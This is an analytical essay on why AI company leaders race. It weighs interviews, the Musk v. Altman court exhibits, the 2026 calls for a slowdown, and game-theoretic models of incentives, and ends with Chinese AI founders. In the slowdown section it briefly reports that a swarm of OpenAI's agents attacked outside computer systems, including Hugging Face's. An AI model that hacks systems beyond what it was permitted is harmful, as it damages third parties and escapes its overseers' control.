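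Former executives may be more candid. One of the scholars Solarino and Aguinis consulted found honesty less of a problem with people who had retired or left, and with managers just below the top. That would favour Hao's approach, although departing employees may have grievances, and many in this industry still hold shares in the company they left or have joined a competitor. Solarino and Aguinis also endorse Jeffrey Berry's advice to ask interviewees to criticise their own case. By asking why a particular critic disagrees, an interviewer can challenge an executive without seeming sceptical.

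Ma and colleagues trust repeated interviews more. In one study, two of them followed eight companies for the first two years after a new chief executive arrived, interviewing each chief executive six to ten times. Trust grew as the interviews went on, and three of the executives compared them to therapy. When two of the researchers asked one new chief executive what he had changed at his firm, he volunteered that people in his position have to make changes, at least symbolically, to be taken seriously. An AI executive might approve a larger model for much the same reason, but probably wouldn't say so on a podcast.

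That kind of candour depended on a promise of confidentiality, which works best when there are many interviewees. Ma and colleagues describe a study involving 108 company directors, who could all agree to be listed publicly because nobody could match a remark to a name. The heads of the leading AI companies are too few to be anonymous in this way. Interviewing many people inside each company, as Roose and Hao did, partly makes up for this, because colleagues can confirm when a decision was made and what the leader said at the time.

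## Private records from Musk v. Altman compared with public explanations

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public some of the founders' correspondence from when they were building the company, and parts of one founder's journal. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they had promised to keep it a non-profit while secretly planning to profit from it. Microsoft, a major investor, was also a defendant. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's return to non-profit status.

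In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the main claims to trial, in a ruling that FindLaw reproduces as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk. A judge at that stage must read disputed evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial, so this was not a finding that he intended to.

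The trial took place in Oakland that spring. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge accepted it. Musk promised to appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on the merits. The court therefore never decided whether the founders had lied or why they acted as they did, but the exhibits can be compared with the founders' public statements.

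### Founding a rival to Google

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He made this "better us than them" argument seven months before OpenAI was founded. In June he proposed a laboratory that would "create the first general AI" and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all." *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (The Verge, 2026) includes the June exchange among the exhibits it summarises.

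The public announcement that December described a non-profit that would develop AI to benefit humanity, without needing to make money. The opening paragraphs that Musk and Altman drafted for it did not mention Google or a wish to be first. Musk told Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent". He had also urged Brockman to announce $1 billion in funding, arguing that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

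The private emails support much of the public explanation. The founders wrote about safety and about who should control AI, which suggests security and ideological motives. Musk wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind" to contrast it with what he considered the "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" of Google's DeepMind. The emails show less sign of a material motive. Altman proposed giving researchers shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. But the founders were more openly competitive in private than in the announcement.

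OpenAI's founding documents also said it would seek to share its technology openly. In January 2016 Hassabis warned Musk that this could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup." Openness was therefore partly a way to compete for researchers. But the founders did not entirely hide their reservations. Two months later Brockman drafted a reply to a magazine's fact-checker saying that giving research away might not be best in the longer term.

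In court, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to Google co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). The emails make Musk's fear of Google credible, but he was recalling the insult more than a decade later, while suing a competitor.

### Fear of DeepMind

Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". That December he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up and that making it a non-profit might have been a mistake. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised OpenAI, urged him in February 2018 to find a way to slow Hassabis down, because she thought a good future was very unlikely otherwise. Musk doubted he could do much.

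Two months later OpenAI published the charter in which it promised to help a careful competitor. Brockman had made a similar argument to Musk in January, in an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI should not risk destroying the world in a close race. This suggests that the charter reflected a view he also held in private. But in the same email he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and one way he suggested keeping it was to "be perceived as" providing a public good. The founders also feared that Hassabis could become a dictator, so they were unlikely to choose him as the competitor to help.

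Musk's fear also served his interests. In January 2018 he told the other founders that OpenAI faced "certain failure relative to Google", then argued that only his car company, Tesla, could hope to compete. Bringing OpenAI into Tesla would have given him more control. His earlier messages are better evidence of fear because he wrote them before this dispute. A November 2018 email to Gabe Newell, a video-game executive, is also better evidence because Newell was outside the dispute. In it, Musk said he had lost confidence in OpenAI as a "counterweight" to Google and would try through Tesla instead.

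The records also contain hints of a status motive. In December 2018 Musk compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he called hopelessly behind his own SpaceX. Altman replied, "None of us want to be Bezos here!" He may only have been humouring Musk, but both men evidently thought falling behind was embarrassing as well as dangerous.

American officials and executives now mention China more than any other rival, but it rarely comes up in these early records. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about Beijing's AI plans and wrote that China would do "whatever it takes" to obtain OpenAI's work. He called this "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed that OpenAI should become a for-profit company and, eventually, a government project. The founders had already been discussing a for-profit company the week before, so concern about China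 did not start that discussion. When OpenAI published this exchange in 2024, it said in an accompanying statement that it was "critical for the U.S. to remain the global leader in AI". OpenAI's leaders had also worried about China in private, but that was not why they founded the company.

### The dispute over control

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money. Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion in total, and wanted to expand from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. His plan included securing "an overwhelming hardware advantage". The founders, including Musk, discussed creating a for-profit company because they did not expect donations to cover the cost.

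They disagreed about who would control it. One proposal gave Musk 51.2% of the shares and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11% each. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected this to change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told him that his terms could leave him with absolute control over AGI. They said OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", whether by Hassabis or Musk. Musk answered that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the non-profit.

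The trial testimony is consistent with this. Brockman said that no one should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI", according to AIChief. Altman recalled that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control after his death, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman was uncomfortable with this. Both men had strong reasons to make Musk look dangerous in court, but their objection predates the trial. In August 2017, Zilis wrote in notes to Musk, her employer, that the founders' non-negotiable condition was a guarantee against any one person having absolute control of AGI.

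The September email also contains the clearest admission of a material motive in these records. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they had not objected to Musk's control sooner because they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions and had thought their shares were good enough. This nearly meets the counterfactual test, because they named a decision they would have made differently without the prospect of money. They presented it as a mistake they were correcting, and may have admitted it partly to regain the others' trust.

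Brockman and Sutskever were also unsure what Altman wanted. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and said his stated reasons had changed. Roose and Hao later had the same difficulty interpreting Altman, but Brockman and Sutskever had it while working with him.

Musk has since presented himself as the defender of the non-profit, but the records show that in November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better. In September 2017 he had an adviser register a for-profit company for OpenAI. When he left the board in February 2018, OpenAI said publicly that his departure would prevent a future conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work. The conflict was real, since Musk told Zilis that month that he planned to recruit three or four OpenAI employees for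 Tesla. But OpenAI's explanation left out the failed negotiations over control.

### Brockman's journal

In September 2017, while considering Musk's terms, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting the terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the non-profit, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

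Musk's lawyers argued that these entries showed greed and deceit. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. He had not invested any of his own money, according to Newsday (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes a lawyer asking him why he had not donated most of the stake to the non-profit. Brockman answered that his financial interests still came second to the mission, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

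OpenAI argued that Musk's side had quoted Brockman's journal out of context, and published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). In one of the most damaging lines, Brockman wrote that if the founders committed to the non-profit and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". In the longer extract, he was working out what he could honestly tell Musk. He then wrote that the statement "must be" that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. So he may have been trying to avoid a lie rather than planning one. He also wrote that converting the company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". But he expected Musk to say they had not been honest with him, and thought Musk would be right.

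A journal also records thoughts the writer may reject the next day. The law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) noted that some of Brockman's entries could be innocuous. Someone can wonder how to become a billionaire without basing any decisions on the answer. In November, Brockman still ranked a well-funded non-profit second, ahead of quitting to start something new.

OpenAI's extracts do not include the $1 billion entry or the later line about making billions, so they offer no context that would make either look innocent. They do show a desire for status, a motive that neither side had much reason to emphasise. After a meeting in which Musk doubted that a non-profit could raise enough money, Brockman wrote that if they succeeded, "we'll really have shown him that we can outperform him". This motive is easier to believe because OpenAI published the line while defending itself on another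 point.

### OpenAI's public explanation in 2019

OpenAI announced its first for-profit subsidiary in March 2019. It said the structure would help it raise capital while serving its mission, which would come before returns to investors. Employees and investors would receive returns only up to a cap.

The private records confirm that OpenAI needed capital. Sutskever had explained this need in 2017, and Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Musk's agreement is especially useful evidence because he later sued over the change. In October 2020, Altman told him that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the best source.

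Altman's financial motive seems weak in these records. He told Musk in August 2018 that he did not plan to take shares in the new company and was "not doing this for the money anyway", though he might want shares if OpenAI failed to build AGI but made something else valuable. He was writing to a donor he hoped to keep on good terms, but forgoing shares would still mean giving up possible wealth. He may still have wanted power or rank, and this evidence doesn't show what motivated the others.

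But the public explanation was incomplete. Altman had shared plans for a commercial hardware venture with Microsoft in March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew, and could not imagine that they had funded an open project so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Gonzalez Rogers also recorded that the cap on profits was more than $250 billion, which would constrain few companies. The announcement did not mention that the founders had argued over shares or that one of them hoped to make a billion dollars.

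### How far to trust private records

These documents avoid some weaknesses of interviews. The founders wrote them close to the events, mostly without a public audience in mind, so they had less chance to revise their reasons in light of later events. But lawyers chose which documents to use. Another Fortune (2026) report says Musk's case depended on showing that the founders had lied to him when he donated. His lawyers therefore had reason to look for remarks about money and honesty.

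Such a search can make ordinary thoughts look revealing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a founder driven by money writes a line like Brockman's in 5% of journal entries, and a founder with other motives does so in 1%. If a researcher picks one entry at random and finds such a line, the likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise a 50% suspicion that the founder is driven by money to 83%. But lawyers can read the whole journal. If it has 200 entries, the chance of at least one such line is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) for a founder with other motives and almost 100% for one driven by money. Finding a line then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.15, which raises the suspicion from 50% to 54%.

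Brockman's entries are stronger evidence than this example suggests, because he linked the money to a decision he was making and returned to the subject two months later. He and Sutskever also admitted the influence of money to their colleagues in the September email. This evidence makes it likely that money affected how Brockman negotiated in 2017, but not that it was his main reason for working on AI.

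Genuine quotations can still mislead. Musk's court filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour. In the longer notes that OpenAI published, he was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to a company that was essentially a philanthropic endeavour. Gonzalez Rogers's January order repeated the filing's version. OpenAI also chose which extracts to publish, and left gaps in them.

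The emails were often attempts to persuade. Musk was asking for control when he described the danger from Google, and Brockman was trying to keep a donor when he praised the non-profit. Some of the most sensitive discussions may have left no record. In December 2018 Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email".

The witnesses testified under oath, and opposing lawyers could confront them with documents, which rarely happens on a podcast. But testimony has its own weaknesses. Brockman had a fortune and a job to protect, and Musk owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. Musk could also be careless with easily checked facts. In 2023 he posted that he had given OpenAI about $100 million, more than twice the amount stated in the court's order.

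### Why OpenAI changed its structure and why it raced

The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI broke a promise to remain a non-profit, so the exhibits explain its change of structure better than its reasons for racing. OpenAI's need for billions of dollars helps explain the change but not the race, because that need came from its founders' desire to compete with Google. If they had only wanted to study AI safety or publish smaller experiments, they might have managed with donations.

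The argument over control explains why the founders separated but not why they all kept pursuing AGI. The remarks about money in Brockman's journal are mostly about which structure OpenAI should choose. OpenAI had already been competing with Google for 21 months when he wrote about making his first billion. He may have wanted to be rich all along, but the 2015 emails give much stronger evidence that the founders were motivated by fear of Google and the wish to decide who would control AI.

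Those motives may have changed. The for-profit company gave founders and employees shares whose value depended on OpenAI's success, which gave them a much stronger financial reason to keep racing than they had in 2015. Most of the revealing exhibits date from 2015 to 2018, so they cannot show how much that reason matters now.

A later email bears more directly on competition. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model that people could run on their own computers, and that he hoped to do so before the rival start-up Stability or anyone else. Willison (2026) quotes his explanation that this would discourage similar releases and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Altman might have wanted this to protect OpenAI's market or because he feared careless newcomers. But the passage Willison quotes contains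 no safety argument, although Altman was writing to the board of a non-profit, which would have welcomed one.

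## AI company leaders and staff who asked for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026, staff at the leading AI companies, and then several of the chief executives, publicly asked for a way to slow AI development. These requests are a more recent test of motives than the court records, which mostly date from OpenAI's first years. A verified joint limit should satisfy leaders who race out of fear, but not those who want to be first if the limit would leave them second.

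### What they asked for

In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Their only request was that the American government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), such tools would have to prove that a slowdown was really happening and apply the same rules to every company at the same time.

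The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) summarised their request as "Slow down". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired the wording for going about as far as it could without losing signatories. A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone would accept an actual limit.

Deseret News counted 1,376 signatories by August, at least a quarter of them anonymous. Company leaders signed too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He also told reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

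On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each company. Anthropic committed to this whatever its rivals did.
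2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Training would continue throughout. Amodei expected a coordinated plan to buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

Musk replied within hours, "Dario is right," and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Musk's reply did not commit him to any specific action. Altman was a little more specific in an interview with Fortune's editor, where he argued for pacing and suggested the leading companies were discussing collective action, as Umoh reports in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*.

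In late November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of its five principles would require companies to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

### Which limits would reveal a motive

Suppose two equally strong companies, A and B, must each decide whether to race or slow down. The figures are invented. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 12% if only one does and 20% if both race. A company that races alone has a 90% chance of finishing first; otherwise each company has a 50% chance. Each leader has a security motive and distrusts the other, so he scores a win by his own company at 100, a win by the rival at 70 and a catastrophe at 0. If both race, for example, each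 leader's score averages 85 without a catastrophe, and the 20% chance of a catastrophe lowers that to 68. The table gives A's score first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 81, 81 | 64, 85 |
| **A races** | 85, 64 | 68, 68 |

Each company's leader scores higher by racing, whatever the other company does. So both race and score 68, although both would prefer the 81 they would get by slowing down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term applied to the AI companies by Axios and by Connor Martin, a former Treasury official, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. A binding limit that both companies could verify would solve the problem, because neither could race while the other slowed down.

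But a leader who cares only about finishing first would accept this limit too. If he scores a rival's win at 0, his expected score is 40 when both race and 47.5 when both slow down, because slowing down reduces the chance of a catastrophe that would prevent him from winning. Support for a limit between equally matched rivals is therefore weak evidence of which motive a leader has. The two motives lead to different choices only when the limit changes who is likely to win.

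Now suppose A is ahead and has a 70% chance of finishing first in an open race. One limit would freeze the order and raise A's chance to 95%. Another would erase the lead and make the chances even. Either limit would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%.

| Leader | Open race | Limit that freezes the order | Limit that erases the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, driven by security | 73 | 94 | 81 |
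| B, driven by security | 63 | 68 | 81 |
| A, driven by status | 56 | 90 | 48 |
| B, driven by status | 24 | 5 | 48 |

The security-driven leaders gain from either limit. The status-driven leader of A wants the freeze but would refuse to give up his lead, while the status-driven leader of B would refuse the freeze but wants A to give up its lead. So if a front-runner accepts a limit that ends its lead, or a follower accepts one that keeps it behind, that is evidence that its leader is driven by security rather than status.

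A refusal is harder to interpret, because a security-driven leader of A would also refuse to give up his lead if he thought B was dangerously careless and scored a B victory at 20 instead of 70. His expected score would be 61 from an open race and 57 from the limit.

Racing can make sense even to someone who expects the race to end badly. The working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to a summary published by UChicago Harris (2026), these companies sometimes keep racing even when the expected value of building AGI is negative, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

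Suppose, using other invented figures, that winning is worth 100 to a company and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to everyone. If a rival races alone, the risk of catastrophe is 12%, so staying out has an expected value of −120. If the company joins, the risk rises to 15%, but it has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Joining therefore has an expected value of 0.85 × 0.5 × 100 − 150, or about −108. This is less bad than staying out, although both companies would be better off if neither raced.

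Leaders can therefore warn about the race and stay in it without being hypocrites. But the Chicago researchers assume that companies see enormous value in being first, whether for money, rank or control. They also found that a company that convincingly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down too. If so, leaders who say they can't slow down alone may be too pessimistic.

### Why supporting an unlikely limit reveals little

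A leader who would refuse a limit can safely call for one if he doesn't expect anyone to impose it. In the second table, the status-driven leader of A loses 8.5 points if a limit erases his lead. If he thinks his endorsement makes such a limit two percentage points more likely, endorsing it lowers his expected score by 0.17 points. A slightly better reputation with recruits or regulators could easily outweigh that loss. This makes the endorsement close to what Fearon would call cheap talk.

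In September 2026 the leaders had good reason to think a binding limit was unlikely. Four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed an accord at the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Since the accord didn't limit any company's progress, a leader with any of the four motives could have signed it.

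The 2026 calls for a slowdown had a precedent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Musk signed it and announced xAI that July. In an interview study published the same year, experts who had signed early explained why. Many had signed to raise an alarm and had not expected the pause to happen or to achieve much. Relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction, and some were more concerned about the pace of competition between companies.

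Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. His change of mind fits his stated reasons, since the incidents he describes happened in 2026. It also fits a status motive, because OpenAI was ahead in 2023 but critics were describing Anthropic as the leader by September 2026. The danger and Anthropic's position changed over the same period, so the timing does not show which persuaded him.

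### What the companies did

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Three days later the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

OpenAI had already slowed down temporarily that summer. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause model training, and called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Curi and colleagues describe a narrower pause that covered only parts of OpenAI's work on frontier models.

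Altman's explanation is fairly credible because the pause followed a specific failure and delayed OpenAI's own work. The pause suggests that fear of losing control can change what OpenAI does, at least for a while. But the company kept expanding its business, launching a large set of new products on 29 September. Basu reports that it was also seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, although Altman had delayed its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

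Anthropic kept expanding too. Global Times lists computing deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and commitments of more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. Anthropic was also paying about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, which Musk runs. He could lose some of that revenue if Anthropic slowed down, although he would gain as a competitor. The spending is consistent with any of the four motives, and the computers can serve existing customers as well as train new models.

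Anthropic's clearest sacrifice was delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, eleven days after the company sold shares to the public. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

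If so, the delay is better evidence than the September statements, because Anthropic risked part of its lead without any promise from its rivals. Outsiders cannot tell how much the delay set Anthropic back, though, without seeing the earlier schedule and knowing whether the chips and data for the new model would have been ready on time. Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the news, but Martin observed that AI shares had fallen after the calls for an industry-wide slowdown in September.

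Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It promised to wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic accepted on its own is less than a quarter of what it would accept if its competitors had to wait too. The prisoner's dilemma predicts such a gap whether a leader is driven by security or status.

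The companies' lobbying is harder to observe. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who wrote that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite". In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. To test if Bores's accusation applies to Anthropic, researchers would need to know whether its lobbyists ask Congress for the same thing.

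### Whether the leading companies were protecting their position

David Sacks, by then a former White House official, called Amodei's September proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times that the leading companies wanted to use a short-term lead to create lasting barriers against others. Both critics had interests at stake. Sacks had promoted American AI while in government, and Zhang works in China, which Amodei also wanted to keep from getting advanced chips.

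In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a more careful version of the charge. Karpf thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first, noting that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thinks every proposal benefits Anthropic, because the government would force Anthropic's rivals to adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

The proposal resembles the limit that freezes the companies' order. Amodei promised that companies would keep their commercial advantage under pacing, so we would expect a front-runner to support it whether he was motivated by safety or status. The two motives are even harder to tell apart because he argues that responsible companies can pull others towards safer practices, and that this works better "if you are the leading company". A leader who believes this has a safety reason to keep his lead, so he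 might refuse a limit that would take it away, even though refusing is supposed to reveal a status motive. Amodei adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind, so by his own account he could give up first place and keep some of that influence.

The main reply to the charge is that companies can want common rules out of self-interest without wanting to shut out competitors. Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Some details of Amodei's November outline support this reading. According to Parekh, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small competitors but not one about to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei insisting that companies that comply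 should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, whereas a company seeking protection would probably have asked for immunity.

The charge also fits supporters at leading companies better than those at companies that are behind, which have little to gain from freezing the current ranking. Yet Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter, and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. Their support would be good evidence against a status motive if they had expected binding limits, but they probably did not, so it is only weak evidence. A better test would be for the companies to negotiate over a draft that specified the limit, the inspectors and the penalties, because those behind would then have to say whether they accepted staying behind.

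### What staff have been asked

The July letter included personal comments from 76 signatories, and a few explained why the race continues. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Shantanu Jain thought that pushing ahead was by default in the interest of companies and countries. Both described the incentives that companies face in general, not what they had seen drive decisions at OpenAI. The comments also came only from signatories who volunteered them.

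Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger but thought the company was "trying its best". Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he believes what he says about the risk, but it does not show why the companies compete. His public statement was more about their conduct than their motives.

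Surveys could reach staff who neither sign letters nor resign. But no published survey appears to have asked AI company staff why their company competes, or whether they think it would stop if its rivals did.

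## Interviews with Chinese AI founders and specialists

American officials and executives often cite China when they explain why they compete. Interviewers have asked far fewer people in China the same question, and the fullest answers come from Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023. He made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. He gave long interviews to the Chinese business outlet Waves in May 2023 and July 2024. Otherwise he had stayed mostly out of public view, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters report from January 2025.

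### What Liang told Waves

In 2023 Waves asked Liang why DeepSeek would do original research when copying published models was cheaper. "It's driven by curiosity," he answered (translated from 于 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*). He wanted to test conjectures, such as whether human thinking is essentially a language process. He added, "If we have to find a commercial reason, we probably can't." He also gave curiosity as the main reason High-Flyer had acquired 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by 2021.

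High-Flyer bought those chips before ChatGPT existed and before the United States restricted chip sales to China, so neither can have been the reason. Trading profits also seem an unlikely motive, since Liang said a few chips would have been enough for that. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, quotes a business partner who remembered Liang as a "very nerdy guy" who "couldn't articulate his vision" beyond saying that he wanted to build the cluster and that it would change the game. That doesn't sound like a business plan, though it could be ambition as easily as curiosity.

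Curiosity is separate from security, material, status and ideological motives, and it has its own counterfactual test. Someone who only wanted to know how intelligence works should be content if a rival found out first and published the answer.

By that test, Liang had a further motive in 2024, which was China's status. When Waves asked what larger thing he was betting on, he said that "Chinese AI can't be in the position of following forever", according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He thought the real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, and that China should contribute to new technology after decades of free-riding. He spoke of joining the innovators, though, not of beating them. Bloomberg reporters who talked to dozens of people familiar with his work formed a similar impression. One of the reporters said on a podcast transcribed by NDTV that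 Liang had made DeepSeek "a sort of a mission to establish China in AI".

### The leaked investor meeting

In May 2026 Liang spoke for almost four hours, including about an hour of questions, to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript leaked in July. 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), a long version on a Chinese business site, carries a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Speech-recognition software produced the text, an AI edited it, and nobody marked who was speaking. But *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that one of the investing institutions told a Chinese newspaper the content was genuine.

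Liang told the investors that DeepSeek pursued AGI for its own sake and that consumer and business products were by-products. He had said much the same to Waves in 2024. That he repeated it to investors, who would normally prefer to hear about revenue, is good evidence that he means it.

He was less consistent about DeepSeek's profits. In 2024 he told Waves that its prices left "just a small profit margin above costs". In 2026 he told investors that its prices recovered the cost of the hardware in ten months, which he equated with a sixfold profit. Costs may have fallen between the two statements, but each also suited its audience. He still said that DeepSeek could charge more without losing many customers. He called the decision not to do so a commercial one, arguing that a company that tried to keep all the gains from AI would fail.

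Commercial survival had become more pressing by then. In 2024 Liang had said that American bans on chip shipments were the problem and that money had "never been the problem". Two years later he said that even all 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) from the funding round would not be enough to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Huxiu (虎嗅网) summarises him as saying that the one interest he would not compromise was keeping his team together, and that the funding had made this easier.

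Liang supplied 40% of the money himself, according to The Low Down. This supports his claim to believe in the project, but it doesn't rule out a financial motive. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, put his fortune at $36 billion, more than double its value before the round.

### Leaders of other Chinese laboratories

Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, also talks about curiosity. In AI Proem's *Moonshot AI's Founder*, he compares AGI to the dark side of the moon, which "remains mysterious". The AI Corner's *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook* summarises a later interview in which he said AGI has no finish line. A leader who believes this has less reason to fear coming second. However, the summary is second-hand and doesn't show whether the interviewer asked about rivals.

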